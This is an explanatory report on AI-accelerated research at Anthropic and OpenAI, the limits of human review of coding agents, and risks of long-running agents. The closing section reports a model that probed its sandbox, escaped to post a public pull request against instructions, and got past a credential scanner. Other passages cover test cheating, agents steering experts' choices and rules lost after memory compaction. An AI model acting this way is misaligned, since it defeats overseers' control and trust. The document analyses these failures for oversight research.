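OpenAI's October success rates, 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, provide a check on Naam's 15-minute figure. Fitting METR's success curve through the middle of these two ranges gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam's figure therefore looks right, although the 80% estimate requires extending the curve well below the shortest of these tasks.

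The flatness is harder to establish because staff choose which tasks to delegate. In Anthropic's internal data, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But another copy of Claude judged the successes, and the rate isn't tied to a task length. The two companies' data measure different work, so neither set refutes the other. OpenAI's data are more useful for predicting unsupervised runs because they measure how success falls as real tasks get longer.

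Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also said, without giving a measurement, that agents advanced more slowly than he expected. Company leaders therefore don't all see the same acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these projections depend on whether AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of the models.

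METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier Anthropic estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

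The result depends on the choice of comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent doubling comes from a low baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

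METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

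In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model gave much higher figures. They estimated they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the company as a whole. The gap between 12 and 2 is a reason not to convert agent numbers directly into progress. Staff also told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw signs that these will soon matter more.

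On METR's newer tasks, time horizons double every 3.6 months, only slightly faster than the four months Anthropic assumed in June. This doesn't support applying the doubled rate to time horizons. A doubling every two months would raise the horizon from 16 hours to 1,024 within a year, about half a year of full-time work. The unreleased models might show a steeper trend, but nobody has published their time horizons.

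The public can learn only a limited amount from the assessment because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR was free to state its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative and withheld a small amount of data altogether. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

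The argument is reasonable, but readers have to take METR's judgment on trust. They also can't assume that the private evidence is more dramatic, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. In one case, though, the private material did suggest faster progress than the public had heard about. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

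Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The central estimate of the speedup is close to two and its interval extends well to either side, so the published data can't show whether Anthropic has met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had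 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra's own extrapolation, which she calls naive, goes much further. She calculates that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could arrive within a year if better AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it and nothing interrupts the cycle. METR gives only tentative support to the assumption that these gains will keep compounding. It saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

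## Why can people not read everything the agents do?

Agents write much faster than people can read. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, each agent produced about 41 tokens per second, or roughly 110,000 words an hour. A person reading silently at a typical speed of 240 words a minute would need more than seven and a half hours to read what one agent wrote in an hour. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the run's whole output.

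Most agents write less than this, because they spend time waiting for programs to finish or for people to reply. Even so, an organisation with thousands of agents has to choose which small part of their work people will look at.

### Reviewers for 30,000 agents

If 30,000 agents, Anthropic's count for August 2026, ran without a break, they would work 5.04 million agent-hours a week. Spending just one minute reviewing each of those hours would take 84,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 2,100 people at 40 hours each. Inc. Russia puts Anthropic's entire staff at a little over 3,500, so the review would occupy about three in five employees full time.

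These inputs are illustrative. If the 30,000 includes idle sessions and only a fifth of the agents are active at any moment, 420 reviewers would be enough to spend one minute on each agent-hour. But if an agent wrote at the Navier–Stokes pace, a reviewer would have time to read only about one word in 460. With all 30,000 agents active, spending ten minutes on each agent-hour would take 21,000 reviewers, six times the company's whole staff.

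### How much review fits into a working day

In practice, the person who starts an agent usually checks its work. Let A be the number of agent workdays per employee per day, and let r be the time that review takes, as a fraction of the agent's working time. Review then fills this share of the employee's day:

A × r

At A = 5.7, OpenAI's latest figure, review takes up the whole working day once it reaches ten and a half minutes per agent-hour (r = 17.5%). At three minutes per agent-hour, it takes 28.5% of the day, or about two and a quarter hours. At that rate, a researcher who keeps 16 agents busy for a full working day would spend 80% of her day on review.

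If A grows and review time doesn't, r must fall. OpenAI's figures, taken at face value, rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 in October. A researcher who spent an hour and a half a day on review at both dates would have had 3.6 minutes for each agent-hour in August and 2 minutes in October. She could pass some of the review to a colleague, but the colleague has agents too, and the average across the organisation stays the same.

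*How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, an October 2026 study by four of the company's researchers, made a similar calculation for Anthropic's own staff, but accounts of the result conflict. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that even non-technical staff would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Inc. Russia also gives half of working time. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) gives more than half a working day per week, about a fifth as much. Non-technical staff use agents for jobs such as watching their email and preparing notes for meetings, so engineers probably have more to read. Even on the lower figure, an employee would spend more than half a day a week just reading, without checking whether any of it was true.

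### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements of review under this kind of load come from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

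By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. This figure covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46. Reviewers have to deal with every pull request, whatever caused the increase.

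Because the company had also grown, its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of changed lines per reviewer probably more than doubled.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number without human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People reviewed more pull requests too, roughly 211 for every 89 they had reviewed earlier, but they could not keep up with the growth in volume.

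Much of the extra reviewing was approval without comment. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at about half as the total grew much larger. This doesn't prove that people stopped reading, because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add. Automated AI review grew from 19% of pull requests to 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

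The usual signs of quality hardly changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo earlier changes, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but are cautious about concluding more. Lenient reviewers will keep the merge rate high even if the code gets worse, and the share of reverts can fall just because the total number of pull requests grows. Neither measure captures code that works today but is hard to maintain, and a security hole would show up only after someone had found it.

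This is one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and keen management. The pattern is less even in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. It found that pull requests with traces of AI authorship received a human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, dropped below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall. Another open-source study, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without explicit review.

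AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. If each change takes longer to review while the number of changes also rises, reviewers fall behind faster than one would estimate from pull request counts alone.

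### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that as its staff pushed more code through the organisation, human code review had "become a new bottleneck". By October it was describing human attention in general as the limit. In its workforce study, the company wrote that "Claude sessions amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input" (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues).

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives this figure as 80% of session time, which the quoted sentence supports. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives it as 80% of session delays, which would show what causes the delays but not how long they last. According to Fortin, the figure covers interactive sessions, which an employee starts and steers, so it doesn't describe agents that work unattended.

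The 80% also includes much more than review, because an agent that asks a question waits while its user has lunch, sits in a meeting or answers another agent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because a paused session uses little computing power and its user can work with other agents in the meantime. The figure is good evidence that people's attention is scarcer than agents' time, but it doesn't show how much work the company loses as a result.

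Managing the agents takes attention too. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems made up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. One Anthropic engineer, quoted by Infobae, compared the job to looking after several children who bring every worry with the same urgency. A question about a file name arrives in the same kind of message as one about deleting a dataset, so the engineer has to read both to find out which matters.

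### Why faster agents make review look expensive

The limit that Amdahl's law sets on partial speed-ups also explains why companies come under pressure to remove the human step. Suppose that an agent needs eight hours for a job and a person needs two hours to review it. The agents then get faster while the reviewer doesn't:

| Agent's time | Review time | Total | Speed-up from dropping the review |
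|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1.25 times |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 times |
| 30 minutes | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 5 times |

The review takes two hours in every row. In the first row, a manager who dropped it would shorten the job only slightly. In the last, review is 80% of the total, so dropping it would cut the job from two and a half hours to half an hour, while even an infinitely fast agent would cut it only to two hours.

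Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition adds to this pressure. If AI companies expect a small lead to grow because each model helps build the next, a company that keeps its reviewers loses time and also falls behind its competitors.

Some of the evidence fits this argument. The company that He and colleagues studied kept pace by letting changes bypass human reviewers. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it is useful alongside human review but doubtful as a replacement. An earlier Anthropic study of its staff found that the number of actions Claude Code took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 within six months. Part of that increase is because better models need less correction.

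A company can respond to the incentive Amdahl's law describes without removing review, however. It can ask for smaller changes and clearer summaries, which take less time to review. Review can also save time, since ten minutes spent on an agent's plan may prevent two days of work on a wrong assumption. Anthropic's staff now spend 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. According to Infobae, the company attributes this to people needing to meet face to face to validate decisions that one person used to make alone. Growth in headcount explains some of the increase, as Inc. Russia notes, but people at Anthropic seem to be adding human checks in some places while removing them in others.

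### Checking the result instead of the work

Managers look at the result of an employee's work instead of reading every step. For some agent work, checking the result takes very little time. When a machine has verified a proof, a mathematician only has to check the statement that was proved, which spares her the 3,500 years of reading.

Anthropic regularly tests its models on a simpler case. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making the code about 52 times faster on average. The checks and a timer are enough to confirm this result, so nobody has to follow the failed attempts. For the data-loading job from earlier, the engineer can similarly run the same data through the old and new programs and compare the outputs.

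In all three cases, someone could define in advance what counts as a correct answer, in a form a computer can test. The check is only as reliable as that definition. In Anthropic's weak-supervisor project, the score was easy to compute, but finding out whether the method worked on production-size models took further research. A model can also pass a test by cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

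Much research has no such test. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. If an agent reports that a new training method doesn't work, the method may be bad or the agent may have set up the experiment wrongly, and a reviewer may have to repeat part of the work to find out which. Companies can automate the quick checks first, so those left for people will tend to be slow ones like this.

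Checking results also leaves out how the agent reached them. The data-loading program could pass every test even if the agent had left a copy of the engineer's credentials on the cluster.

### Checking a sample

The company could instead have people read a random sample of runs. If a fault occurs in a fraction q of all runs, a sample of n runs contains at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

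If a fault occurs in one run per thousand, a sample of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one example. At ten minutes per run, reading the sample takes 500 hours, a week's work for 12 or 13 people. Sampling is therefore a practical way to learn about common faults, such as skipping tests or reporting success too early. Once reviewers have seen one example, engineers can look for the cause and perhaps correct it for every agent.

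If a fault occurs in one run per million, a sample of 10,000 runs has only a 1% chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would need to read about three million runs, which would take 500,000 hours. At most organisations a fault that rare might never occur. But Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week at Anthropic. If each transcript counts as one run, the fault would occur there 50 to 100 times a week.

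The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they miss it half the time, the chance of catching the one-in-a-thousand fault by reviewing 3,000 runs falls from 95% to 78%. Ten minutes is also far too little time to review a long run. If one run in a thousand lasts two days, the sample will contain about three of them, and each would take around 370 hours to read in full at the Navier–Stokes pace.

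Sampling, like any review after the fact, comes too late to prevent damage. If reviewers find a sampled run in which an agent deleted data or sent a credential to an outside system, they still can't tell from that run which others had the same problem.

A company can improve its chance of catching harmful faults by sampling more heavily from the runs where a fault would do the most harm. Suppose that a fault affects one run in a million, but occurs only in runs that can change training code, and that these make up one run in a thousand. The fault then affects one in a thousand of those runs, so a random sample of 3,000 of them gives a 95% chance of catching it. The same sample would miss a fault that occurs only in other runs.

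## When a person does check an agent's work, how reliable is the check?

Reviewers miss much of what they read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which professional software testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, although each command was shown on their screen. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers two explanations that predate AI agents.

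### Over-trust and fading attention

*Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to defer to a machine's verdict even against one's own judgment. It can make people act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Skill doesn't reliably protect people from relying too much on software. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammogram readers judged cases with and without software that helps detect cancers. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people is a small group, but a plausible explanation is that the software misses some hard cases a skilled reader would have found alone, and an unmarked scan may lead her to stop looking too soon.

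Attention also fades over a long watch, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed the effect of rarity in 2005 with a search task modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can therefore be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because their users become complacent. Wolfe's figures support this in that the volunteers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but fewer targets would get through in total. In 1,000 images, the volunteers would miss 3 of 10 rare targets, compared with 35 of 500 common ones. So a more reliable agent is still safer under the same review, unless its remaining faults are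 much more harmful.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code originally paused for the user's approval before every shell command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue".

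Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But it does explain how they get into the habit of approving without reading. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. A careful user then spends about five and a half hours reading for each dangerous command she finds. A user who clicks "yes" immediately gets the same result for the other 999 commands without spending that time.

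Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that lets the agent act without approval or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to find out how well people read the prompts that remain. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

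The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would, but they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it was replacing the prompts with an AI classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. Developers may well do better than 13.6% on their own projects, but they would have to do several times better for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

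The same users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must come from users changing their minds rather than catching errors. Still, a plan is written in ordinary language before the work starts and concerns something the user has an opinion about, while a shell command is one of dozens and may be hard to read.

### The trial with a coin flip

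Professionals who delegate an analysis are supposed to make the important choices themselves. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in which Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested whether this happens. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for its members.

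The analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. They could measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare changes before and after farms joined the programme, or compare the farms directly with statistical adjustments. They also had to decide whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or all members, and whether to give large farms more weight.

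According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 65% of the participants had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that the task required. Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the cooperative's board had set a threshold of only 3 to 4%.

For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers instructed the agents to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it (Mediafax, *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*). They didn't tell the analysts about this.

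The coin flip also supplied the comparison condition. An analyst who ignored the agent would agree with it half the time, whatever her own preferences, because the coin was as likely to land on her option as on the other. In fact, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Suppose that they simply followed the agent in a share d of the decisions and ignored it in the rest. Then

d + (1 − d) / 2 = 0.86

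which gives d = 0.72. It is as if the agent had settled 72% of the decisions. (Wright's article gives the result as 86% of participants, but it is the average share of decisions.) Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to cover to 92% on the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel, a Ukrainian news site.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. When the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed.

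Neither option was wrong, so the 86% measures how often analysts followed the agent, not how often they made a mistake. It was sensible for an analyst to accept a good argument, and she couldn't have known that the agent's side had been picked by coin toss. Anthropic had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, and the trial covered only one task. The trial does show that an expert's approval adds little independent judgment when she has heard only the agent's side of a question, but it doesn't show that experts would accept an obvious mistake from an agent.

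The analysts also gave unreliable accounts of how they made their decisions. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of the analysts, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. The Transmitter describes a similar result among estate agents. Their valuations followed listing prices that researchers had manipulated, but most denied that the price had affected them. A company therefore learns little by asking reviewers to confirm that they used their own judgment.

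The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap of 18 points among 50 people could easily be due to chance. By then the analysts had a numerical estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for persuasion. However, the agent had already influenced the choices behind the estimate.

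Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the agent users. Mediafax reports that the 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors. The trial also gives no reason to think that the 50 would have done better work alone.

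### Right numbers from one fly

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on routine research tasks. They distinguish auditing after a run, monitoring during it and steering before it starts. Their cases show how each can fail even when the person checking is an attentive expert.

In the auditing case, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted error and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the problem only when they reviewed the agent's method.

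Even a simple question can produce a long record for a person to review. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was given a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. To produce an answer of two city names, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

In the monitoring case, which concerned flies' leg movements, an agent had to label each video frame by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked such work with a simple plot. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on the plot should too, and gross errors are easy to see. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The plot still looks right, and the code runs without an error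 message. The team reviews runs afterwards instead of watching them live, so this case illustrates what a live monitor would have to notice but doesn't test whether anyone would notice it.

The scientists steering the agent had to decide how much to tell it. With a short instruction, the agent had to work out more of the method itself and could make wrong assumptions. A detailed instruction required the scientists to do much of the thinking in advance, so the agent saved them less work and its success was less informative. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instruction, but the detailed one cost more because it used more tokens.

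These cases come from one laboratory, so they don't show how often such faults occur. But they support Passi and Singh's main argument that the power to intervene is useless unless people know enough to see when to use it. In their view, companies tend to provide pause buttons and confirmation prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

### When the reviewer can't follow the work

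More time wouldn't have helped a reviewer who didn't know that counting works differently in the two languages. As agents take on specialised work, fewer people in an organisation know enough to check it, and the person who has to approve it may not be one of them. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, argues that a manager may have the formal right to decide but tends to approve what her subordinates propose if they prepared the options and know more about them. An agent that has spent two days on a problem is in the subordinate's position. It has tried alternatives that its user never saw, and it chooses which of them to include in its proposal.

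The problem is worse when the agent's summary is the reviewer's only source. In the data-loading job, the agent might report that the new program gives the same results as the old one. The colleague who reads the summary can question whether the test was a good one, but he has no way to tell from it if the agent ran the test three times and reported only the run that passed.

Such omissions limit how many faults any reviewer can catch. If summaries mention 60% of faults and a reviewer recognises 80% of those, she catches 48% overall. Even a perfect reviewer would catch only 60%. Asking the agent to explain itself may not raise that limit. Passi and Singh point out that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the system's log of commands or a test she runs herself.

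### Where experts do catch errors

Experts do catch agents' mistakes, as the biologists did with the single fly. In its economic research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that subject experts succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Knowledge of the subject mattered, not skill at coding. Experts had a modest advantage over people with intermediate knowledge. They may also choose more suitable tasks, so the study can't show how much of the advantage comes from better checking.

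The biologists could also check the work against the laboratory's standard method and their knowledge of how a walking fly moves, neither of which depended on the agent's account. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had no such standard for their four choices, and the agent influenced them most on those choices. Expert review is probably more reliable when an organisation has written down in advance what acceptable work looks like, including the method.

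### Fewer prompts and separate reviewers

A company can reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending files outside. The engineer might then see five prompts per job instead of a hundred. That alone would probably not be enough, since testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so the content of the prompts has to change too. "Delete the only copy of this dataset?" is easier to judge than a line of shell code, for the same reason that users argue with plans. Passi and Singh similarly recommend a few well-chosen cues over a complete log, and an interface that lets users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Their fieldwork didn't test whether these features improve detection.

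A second reviewer can help if her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. Two such reviewers who each miss half of all faults would together miss a quarter. But if both read the same summary, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second will add little.

In Anthropic's tester study, the testers' mistakes overlapped with the AI classifier's. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of those if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, but they refused only 6. Adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

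To be more independent, the second reviewer could start from the original data and make the main choices before seeing the agent's recommendation. Someone else should then compare those choices with the recommendation, because in the trial, forming an opinion first gave people limited protection from being swayed once the agent argued against it.

### Planted errors

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the people who review agents by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for an attacker, and counting how often the reviewers miss them. US airports and clinical laboratories already use this method. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray feeds and measures how often screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the test's organisers but not to the laboratory.

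Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they make faults less rare. If one run in a thousand has a real fault and the company plants an error in one run in fifty, a reviewer sees a fault about every 48 runs. Wolfe's results suggest that she would then miss fewer real faults, provided the planted errors resemble them.

Anthropic's study used dangerous commands as planted errors, but it tested people in the position of ordinary users. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the staff who carry out safety reviews. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step or the AI summaries that feed into it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

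Anthropic's staff review about 50 trajectories a week. If the company tested its reviewers by planting a flaw in one of every ten, it would need 20 weeks to collect 100 results. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100 flaws, the true detection rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%. Planting more flaws would give an answer sooner but leave reviewers less time for real trajectories.

Testing reviewers with planted flaws would also tend to overstate how well they catch real ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, and reviewers may learn to recognise the style of the planted flaws. Staff can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch unfamiliar ones. Staff also have to record every planted flaw and remove it before it takes effect, or the test could put a real security hole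 into the company's code.

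## What changes when an agent runs for days instead of minutes?

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The same model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often one distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company then withdrew the model for a time because it had got past restrictions in ways that tests before deployment had not caught.

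### A result posted in the wrong place

In one internal evaluation, an AI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The AI model found a training method that improved the result significantly. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked access to outside systems, so the model searched for a way out, found a weakness after about an hour and opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

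OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The idea did no harm, but a company can't take back information that strangers have copied, and the same weakness might have exposed more valuable information.

In another case, other systems had already submitted successful solutions to the problem the model was working on, but those solutions were private. The model tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A credential scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model worked around it. The model stated this purpose in its comments to the user and in its recorded reasoning. Anyone who read the whole trajectory could have seen what was happening, but the scanner checked only one action at a time.

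OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access several weeks before it published the report. OpenAI says it discovered the incidents because use was limited and monitored, but doesn't explain who or what noticed each one, or how many runs had none. The report is therefore good evidence that such failures happen, but doesn't show how often.

### More attempts at a blocked goal

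Earlier models usually stopped at a barrier and returned to the user, so a sandbox with a small gap in it could hold for a long time. If each attempt to get out has a 2% chance of finding the gap, a model that tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting out. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. If the sandbox has no gap, more attempts won't help, but if it has one, an agent that learns from its failures will improve its chances as it goes.

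Short tests can also miss problems caused by persistence. The model took about an hour to get out of the sandbox, so a 30-minute test would have found no escape. OpenAI concludes that evaluations should resemble real use in the length of their runs as well as in their tasks. Such tests are slow for a model meant to work for days or weeks, because each run takes as long as the work itself.

A company can't train an agent not to persist, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle won't solve hard problems. Instead, it has to teach the agent to distinguish obstacles that are part of the task, such as a crashed job, from those that somebody put there on purpose.

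### Rules that drop out of view

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, but it doesn't say whether this contributed to the GitHub submission. The model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack, or it may have remembered it but given more weight to the contest's rules. A reminder would help only if the model had forgotten the instruction.

An agent can lose an instruction during compaction, since the summary may omit it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens and what the agent does afterwards. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then some routine work, and finally a request that would break the rule. All seven models obeyed every time when they could see the full history, but they broke the rule in 30% of cases after a single compaction.

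In the runs that an AI judge checked for this, agents never broke a rule that remained in the summary, but broke 38% of those that had been dropped. Chen also had some models continue from summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from those of DeepSeek's model. A company that tests only how well a model follows rules would miss this weakness, which is in the software that manages the model's memory.

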